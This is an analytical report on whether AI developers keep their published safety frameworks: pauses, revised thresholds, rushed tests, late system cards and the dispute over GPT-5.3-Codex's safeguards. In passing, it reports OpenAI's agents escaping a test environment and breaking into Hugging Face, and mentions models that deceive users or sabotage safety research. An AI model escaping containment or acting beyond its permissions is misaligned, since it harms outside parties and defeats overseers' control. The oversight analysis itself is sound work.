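A developer that hasn't announced a launch date can postpone the launch without telling anyone. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons. The model was days from release, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic released it on 24 February. Customers could not have known if the warning had delayed the release by a week.

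Outsiders can also miss longer delays. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. When Amodei announced the release pause in an essay three weeks later, the gap since the last launch still looked normal. Without the essay, outsiders might not have suspected a pause until January.

Unannounced delays could make the true rate much higher. If the two companies announced only one safety hold in three, the true number would be 15 out of 34, or 44%, but there is no good evidence for that fraction or any other. A company might keep a delay quiet to avoid alarming customers or helping a rival, or because teams miss internal deadlines so often that nobody thinks to mention it.

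Publicity can also inflate the count, because a developer may gain by announcing a safety delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The essay contained other news, and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating all weekend, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the delay. But investors didn't punish the company for it. Amodei has also argued that responsible practices attract staff, customers and favourable coverage, and that rivals then copy them. If he is right, these benefits partly make up for what a company loses by delaying, and they give it a reason to describe an ordinary slip as a safety decision.

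A shortage of computing power strengthens that temptation. In September 2026, Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with OpenAI's staff while heavy use of Astra was straining the company's computers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve its existing customers gains less by launching another model on time, so it loses less by pausing. A pause is then weaker evidence of what the company would give up for safety, even if the safety concern is real.

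The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it can be to separate the harm a delay does to a developer from the credit it brings. OpenAI announced the hold the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model to show. It was also the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under growing pressure to prove that it could control its products.

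### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

Preparing safeguards early prevents delays that the rule would otherwise cause. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both launched with protections that their developers' frameworks required, and neither appears in the table of holds. The rule may have worked better in those cases than it did with Astra, because the companies did the work early enough to avoid a delay.

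A gate that never restrains anybody would also produce few delays. Suppose that a quarter of launches reach a new threshold, and that a careful developer has its safeguards ready in time in four cases out of five. Its gate would delay 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of launches. Now imagine a developer that ignores its thresholds, but cites one in 2% of launches when it needs more time anyway. The chance of seeing exactly one threshold delay in 34 launches is

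34 × 0.05 × 0.95^33 ≈ 31% for the careful developer, and

34 × 0.02 × 0.98^33 ≈ 35% for the other one.

Both kinds of developer would be about equally likely to produce the observed record, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which kind they are dealing with. Other assumptions would give different figures, but a single case can't distinguish between two low rates.

Medical pilot trials were easier to interpret because researchers reported how many had missed their targets. We know roughly how many AI launches went ahead, but not how many models first failed a test or had inadequate safeguards at some point.

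Four kinds of record would help:

| Record | If the gate works | If it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch dates, fixed before testing, and actual dates | Launches slip after bad results | Launches slip for other reasons, or go ahead despite bad results |
| Test limits and minimum safeguard levels, with the dates staff set them | Staff set them before seeing the results | Staff set or loosen them afterwards |
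| Dates when work on safeguards started and finished | Work starts early and finishes before launch | Models launch with the work unfinished |
| Internal reviewers' advice and the leadership's decisions | Reviewers sometimes advise waiting, and leaders listen | Reviewers never object, or leaders overrule them |

To show how often safety results delayed a launch, a developer's records would have to include models it abandoned or changed before outsiders knew about them. Otherwise the developer could keep retraining a model until it passed and report only the last attempt. The records would also need to be written when each decision is made, since a developer writing its reasons months later would already know how the launch turned out.

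Some of this paperwork may soon exist. OpenAI proposed structured safety documents in September 2026, and dated copies could show what staff believed before they saw the next results. Developers wouldn't need to publish all of it. Anthropic now has outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with what it calls "employee-like access". If that access includes launch plans and early drafts of test reports, the evaluators could compare planned launch dates with actual ones and publish only the number of launches that were delayed after a bad safety result.

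## When and why have developers changed their criteria?

A developer can also avoid a delay by rewriting a rule before its model is due for release. Sometimes a developer should revise its rules, because the first frameworks, written in 2023, dealt with abilities that no model yet had and were bound to contain some mistakes.

### Telling a revision from a moved goalpost

Five questions help to separate a justified revision from a moved goalpost:

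1. Did the developer make the change before or after it saw the relevant results?
2. Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it?
3. Did the developer announce it?
4. Did it give a reason that outsiders can check?
5. Did the change alter a pending release?

Test results may reveal that a threshold is badly written, so a late change can be honest. The worst case is when a developer sees the results, loosens a rule for a model awaiting launch, and gives a reason nobody can check, because the advance rule then no longer constrains the developer at all.

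| Change | Relevant results already in? | Looser or tighter? | Announced? | Checkable reason? | Pending release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Yes, a year of them | Mostly looser | Yes | Partly | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later, effect unclear |
| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Unclear | Both | Partly | Partly | None known |
| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Mostly looser | Yes | Partly | o3 a day later, probably no effect |
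| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Probably | Looser | Yes | Partly | Claude Opus 4 eight days later, may have mattered |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold (September 2025) | Unclear | Tighter | Yes | Partly | None known |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Yes | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting | Yes | Mostly | None known |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Unclear | Slightly looser | Yes | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview the same month, effect unclear |
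| Anthropic 3.2 (April 2026) | Not relevant | Tighter | Yes | None given | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 (May 2026) | Probably | Mostly looser | Yes | Partly | Claude Fable 5 two weeks later, may have mattered |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Probably | Both | Yes | Yes | None known |
| OpenAI's new requirements (August 2026) | Yes | Tighter | Yes | Yes | Delayed GPT-6 Astra |

The developers disclosed all eleven changes, though a list of public changes could hardly include a secret one.

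Several of the looser rules came shortly before a launch, which can easily happen by chance. Anthropic launched 16 main models in the 1,147 days between its first policy and Fable 5.2, so about 20% of those days fell within two weeks before a launch (16 × 14 ÷ 1,147). In 2026 the figure was about 30%. This timing is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, but it is a reason to look closely at what the change did.

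### OpenAI's bar for release

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, once before safeguards and once after. It could release the model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI rates what the model can do, and it may release a model rated high once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

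Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could already release a model that was high risk before safeguards, as long as the safeguards brought it down to medium. But that framework described medium risk in each area, and the model with safeguards had to fit the description. Version 2 has no such description, so OpenAI has more room to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI also added its marginal-risk clause in 2025. It tightened its criteria for internal use, which the earlier framework had largely left out, by requiring safeguards before some models are used internally on a large scale.

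OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which was one of its four areas in 2023. At that time, a model counted as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now tracks three areas and handles persuasion through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. It said the framework should cover only dangers that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is immediate or irreversible. OpenAI had already rated several models medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked a release, so it knew that persuasion might soon block one.

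The company released o3 the day after it published version 2. Under version 2, o3 didn't need a persuasion rating. The company concluded that o3 was below High in all three remaining areas, so the new rule for High models didn't affect the launch.

Five months later, by contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company can tighten its criteria this way without giving up much if its models are far from reaching the new threshold. Still, the addition weakens any claim that persuasion can't be part of a framework for severe risks.

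In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Astra finding and the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to combine its new monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It applied those measures before the new text was ready, which delayed work on Astra. Although OpenAI made this change after seeing the results and while a release was pending, it wasn't loosening its criteria to ease the release, because the new rules made the launch harder.

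The rewrite seems unfinished. On 3 September, OpenAI was still rating Astra under the 2025 thresholds. It has since published parts of the new approach, including the staged reviews it described in November, but apparently not a version 3 of the framework. More than three months after the announcement, outsiders therefore have to work out OpenAI's current rules from an old framework and several newer statements, without knowing which applies if they conflict.

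### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's first big revision, in October 2024, removed much of what had made its original policy easy to check. Version 1.0 relied on tests chosen in advance and set numbers for the computing power testers should devote to elicitation and the safety margin they should leave below a threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a requirement that Anthropic argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

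Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both problems are real, but a company that picks its tests model by model regains the choice that an advance rule is supposed to remove. When Anthropic announced the revision, it also admitted that it had fallen short of some of the old requirements, including the safety margin in one area.

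The same revision reduced what one threshold required. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have needed ASL-3 protections. Under version 2.0, reaching that level led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally described didn't call for ASL-3. The revision also tightened the criteria in one way, by adding a threshold for AI research.

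In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't come in neat levels. The changelog at the back of the policy records the decision, but in the summary on its public log, Anthropic described only additions, such as a new threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

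On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, whether that access is standing or temporary. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion was in a footnote, while the main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers covered.

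Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger from weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. Outsiders can check this argument, and it has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people an unprotected model.

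We can't tell whether Anthropic would have missed the old standard. Even if it had, Opus 4 might have launched on time, because the policy would still have allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. But Anthropic cut the requirement just before it first had to meet it, so people could reasonably suspect that it would have fallen short. Anthropic could have addressed that suspicion by showing that its security already satisfied the earlier wording.

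### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced most of the policy's structure on 24 February 2026:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not good enough | Restrict deployment, and pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the upper AI research threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
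| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written argument that the risks are acceptable | No threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No threshold | A threshold, with the risks described in reports |
| Public reporting | Summaries when a model launches | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

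Anthropic kept its existing protections, and Williams and Freund stress that it lowered only its promises for the future. Under a new rule, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, governments had become less willing to regulate, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Few outsiders would have noticed Anthropic loosening the criteria this way, so it deserves some credit for making the change openly.

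The timing is less favourable to Anthropic. On 10 February, it said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold for that capability. Staff had been discussing a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025, so the change wasn't simply a reaction to one model, but Anthropic did retire the criterion just as its models were getting close to it. Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, followed in April, and Anthropic never had to decide whether it met the old threshold.

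### The escape clause

Anthropic's promise already had an exception, as defenders of the rewrite often point out, but it was much narrower at first. Williams and Freund describe version 1.0 as allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only where AI could help with defence.

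Anthropic broadened this clause in version 2.0. The new clause, which was still footnote 17 in version 2.2, applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, adopted six months later, applies only if a rival has already released a dangerous model.

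Anthropic didn't use this clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its stated worry was that careful developers would pause while careless ones set the pace, and in the current policy Anthropic still says this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that waiting until Anthropic needed the clause might have been defensible, but he preferred to change the policy earlier.

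Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals had weaker ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead, a reversal that Williams and Freund note. The two policies can lead to the same result if everyone knows what competitors are doing, so the reversal matters most when that isn't known. If Anthropic couldn't tell how well a rival protects its models, it would keep its strong safeguards under the old policy but have no grounds to add them under the new one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply.

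### Had Anthropic made a promise?

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and create agreement about the risks. He argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks the policies did succeed in pushing companies to build safeguards. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, for example, needed cooperation from teams across the company, and he doubts it would have built such good ones without its policy.

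The higher levels had the opposite effect, in his view. Protecting a model's weights from the most capable states within a couple of years would have meant pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect was similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals. Staff therefore had a target they couldn't reach and a strong reason not to declare a threshold reached. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a personal stake in the company's success.)

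He may well be right about what he intended, but the policy's wording was stronger, and someone who read it correctly could still expect a pause. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0, Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

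In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that abandoning the old rule openly was better than breaking it quietly. He also agreed that Anthropic shouldn't pause merely because it had once said it would. But he objected that people had relied on the promise. He argued that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences even if breaking it is the right decision, because otherwise people have little reason to trust its next one. He thought Anthropic should now describe what it "intends" to do and stop calling it a commitment.

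Much of his evidence comes from LessWrong, a forum where AI researchers debate safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. While version 1.0 was in force, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger dismissed a critic who doubted that it set clear conditions for a pause. Hubinger quoted the pause commitment and pointed to the promise to define the conditions for stopping at the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise 11 months before version 3.0.

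Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had said only that the lines were clear, and had never said they wouldn't move. That is a fair reading of his words, but if the company can move a line whenever it becomes inconvenient, outsiders can't learn much from the line about what the company will do when it gets there. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, was more willing to accept the criticism. He supports version 3.0, but said the original text and many staff statements had "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments", and that this showed poor judgement. He included himself among those at fault.

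The policy always allowed amendments. Under version 2.2, the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect. Anthropic used this process to change its rule, and did so before any model forced a decision. But it broke an expectation that it had encouraged and benefited from. The escape clause doesn't excuse this, because Anthropic never claimed that the clause's conditions had been met.

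Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company. But they wanted more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

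Their argument depends heavily on the prediction that Anthropic wouldn't have kept its word. That prediction is plausible, but the rewrite made it impossible to test. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, had a different concern. He worried that without a threshold that can halt development, danger may rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept O-ring damage little by little.

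Events later in 2026 complicate both sides' predictions. Karnofsky didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra partly because of a written threshold, although the interruption was short. For his part, thezvi expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to continue, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for a long time at serious cost. Anthropic has since held back new models and put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If those delays prove long and costly, they will show that a company can stop without a binding rule, but not that it can be relied on to do so.

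### Goals in place of duties

Karnofsky expected the roadmap to serve some of the old policy's purpose, since staff would want to meet goals that the company had announced. One goal was to outdo the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic (2026) reported that its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, taking one or two days where the contests had taken weeks or months. This is the kind of result Karnofsky hoped for, though the company might have built the system without the roadmap.

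Other goals have been easier to change. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed a deadline for research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It announced the change, and its reason was sensible. In October it said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. However, it had put less effort into physical security than the prototype would need.

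In October, Anthropic also retired a goal about keeping its models' behaviour in line with its published principles. It had tested its own alignment arguments less than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic said it was still considering which alignment goals would work best. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it retired the goal because of what it had learned or because it had fallen short, and the policy sets no consequence in either case.

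### Thresholds that moved in 2026

Smaller changes followed the rewrite. In version 3.1, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity in its AI research threshold by choosing the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, but thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't used it by August.

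In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5. The old wording, which was still on the roadmap page in October, applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold is higher for ability, because the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, but lower for harm, because the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

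The higher bar seems to have affected Anthropic's assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but didn't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, "significant" uplift might have been enough, unless the potential damage fell short of the older, higher level. Declaring the threshold reached wouldn't have blocked Fable 5 outright, but Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

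Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it was concerned about. This has some merit, since a good search engine could also "significantly help". But thezvi worries that the new wording covers only replacing experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. To show that it hadn't relaxed the criterion, Anthropic could publish its assessment of the same models under both wordings.

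In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold again. It excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. For example, suppose effective computing resources used to grow ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI, but AI tools bring growth back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth (3 × 3 = 9), but it is no faster than before.

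The reasoning is clear enough for anyone to check, but Anthropic no longer gives outsiders one of the numbers. In version 2.2, it estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so a doubled pace meant roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.4 gives only a hypothetical example. It also requires that at least 200 employees, rather than all regular-clearance staff, see a completely unredacted Risk Report, but Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version.

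Anthropic still had to act on this threshold after narrowing its wording in July, because it declared the threshold met four months later. That is good evidence that the change wasn't simply a way to avoid an unwelcome finding. The July change is the only one of Anthropic's 2026 threshold changes that a later result has tested.

After reading the August report, thezvi said he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold or find another way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to add protections if a model seems dangerous but technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they believe it shouldn't count, and to accept some real burden before changing it, particularly when a launch is pending. That burden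 would usually be modest with thresholds like Anthropic's current ones, which mostly require more protection and reporting.

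## Have developers kept to the procedures they published?

A developer can also break its rules without changing them. It may skip or rush a test, publish a required report late or not at all, or release a model without a safeguard that its framework requires. A missing safeguard can expose people to harm immediately, while a late report mainly leaves outsiders uninformed. After a rushed test, even the developer may not know that a safeguard was needed.

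### Anthropic's own list

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four shortfalls:

| Rule | What Anthropic did | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Use the autonomy tasks named in the policy | Used different tasks without amending the policy | Stopped fixing the tasks in the policy |
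| Draw out what a model can really do | Left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| Design tests to leave a sixfold safety buffer | Did not design the tests in one area to show this | Dropped the fixed figure |

The missed deadline is the clearest breach but the least important. Anthropic later estimated that effective computing resources normally grow 35-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow by about 3% in three days (35^(3/365) ≈ 1.03).

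The buffer, meaning how far short of the dangerous level a model still is when the tests give a warning, matters more. Anthropic's original policy set it at a factor of six in effective computing resources and required a new test whenever those resources had grown fourfold. A model that only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have a margin of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). If the real buffer was only threefold, the model could become dangerous between tests. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because models were improving smoothly, but admitted that it had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence, so it didn't know how to show that it met its own requirement.

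Anthropic's use of different autonomy tasks resembles the outcome switching that the COMPare team found in medical trials. Its change was easier to justify than most, because Anthropic had described the original tasks as placeholders in its policy, which didn't clearly require an amendment to replace them. Anthropic also considered the new tasks a stronger test.

Anthropic loosened three of the four rules after missing them. It had reasons (the extra three days, for example, gave its staff time to improve the tests), and it promised to track its compliance better. But a developer that loosens each rule it misses will eventually have a policy that only describes what it already does. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would probably not have learned of these shortfalls otherwise.

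### Testing to fit a launch date

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the leadership's launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person familiar with the work told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

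OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been long enough to complete the tests, but agreed that this was not the best way to do them.

OpenAI may not have broken any rule, because its framework set no minimum time for testing. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about how to write release criteria than as evidence of a broken promise. If staff had found something alarming on the sixth day, they would have had to ask for a delay after the launch party had been planned.

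In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing periods from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that testers had six months and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

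Automation can make a shorter test just as good, but it would have to speed up the work a great deal. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability in 60 days, and are equally likely to find it on any day that they haven't found it yet. Their chance of finding it in a week is

1 − 0.5^(7/60) ≈ 8%

If automation makes them five times as fast, the chance rises to about 33%. They would have to work almost nine times as fast to get it back to 50%. That kind of speed-up is realistic for some tests, since a computer can run a thousand hacking attempts overnight, but not for a trial in which beginners spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

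The *Financial Times* also reported concerns that safety tests often used earlier versions of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical, which outsiders can't check without access to both.

### Reports that came late or left things out

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model rated medium risk or below. Customers couldn't read the results behind that rating until OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

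Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short report on it 22 days later. Critics complained that the report didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and Google later added results from its tests under the framework. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public releases, and at Seoul it had promised transparency more generally. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, *TIME* reported.

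Google said in its defence that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. The model became generally available on 17 June, so by Google's reading the first report was two months early. Google told *TIME* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside groups had tested the model, although the UK's AI Security Institute received it only after the March release.

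The dispute is about what counts as a release. Members of the public were already using the model in March, and labeling it "experimental" did not reduce the harm they could do with it. If experimental models are exempt, a developer can postpone its report for as long as it keeps the label.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline for the framework itself. It published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. xAI published the final framework in August. In the meantime, it had launched Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card, which it also published in August.

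Developers can also publish a report on time but leave out information they promised to include. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

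OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had rated all of these models.

A reader can work out Astra's missing cyber tier, because the newer framework's third cyber tier matches the old Critical level. The *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control or manipulation, so a reader can't work out Astra's tiers for those. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but it published no loss-of-control tier for Astra, though OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

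### The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented claim that a developer released a model without a required safeguard is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) listed the model's protections against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities.

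The dispute is about a different set of protections, which guard against harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's framework requires these protections for a model that is High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

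OpenAI replied that these protections weren't required, and didn't claim to have them. It said the rule was meant for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

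Critics disputed both steps of this argument. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

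OpenAI also handled doubt in two different ways in the same launch. It couldn't rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the model fell short. Either approach can be defended, but OpenAI used the cautious one only where its safeguards were ready and the lenient one where they apparently weren't. That makes it look as though OpenAI applied its release criteria to suit its launch plan.

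The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, and its reading of the rule may be what the framework's writers intended. But if a company first explains an ambiguous rule in the document announcing a launch, nobody has a chance to object before the launch. By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a finding on the allegation. California's attorney general told Nolan in February that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

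The same question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible appeared to have met the framework's criteria for Critical, and the Midas Project's founder agreed. If they were right, the halt in OpenAI's framework should have applied to that model before August, when the company said Astra might be rated Critical.

The break-in led California to open a formal investigation in August and serve OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal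 policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

### What the scorecards measure

Individual cases can't show how often companies keep their promises, because people write about the failures. Several groups have tried to assess companies more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. METR has counted the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly.

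| Scorecard | Companies | Evidence up to | Result | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | 31 December 2024 | 13% to 83%, average 53% | What companies disclose |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | 20 | December 2025 | 12 had published one | Whether a document exists |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 9 | 3 June 2026 | 0.33 (F) to 2.66 (C+), where 4.0 is an A | Disclosure and policies, with some conduct |

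Wang and colleagues turned eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered them for each company using only its own publications, not leaks or news reports. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers before the team discussed the rest. A company got the point if its publications showed that it had done what it promised, so a zero could mean either that it hadn't done it or that it hadn't published the evidence.

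OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, for a period that includes the launch of GPT-4o. The questions cover whether a company tests its models and reports the results, but not how many days the testers had or how long the public waited for the report. A company can score well while rushing its tests.

Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they made no such products. The eight that did averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit 17%.) Some secrecy about security is sensible, so a low score is only weak evidence that a company's weights are easy to steal.

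The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may take their commitments more seriously, or they may have more staff to write reports. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether making them changed what any company did.

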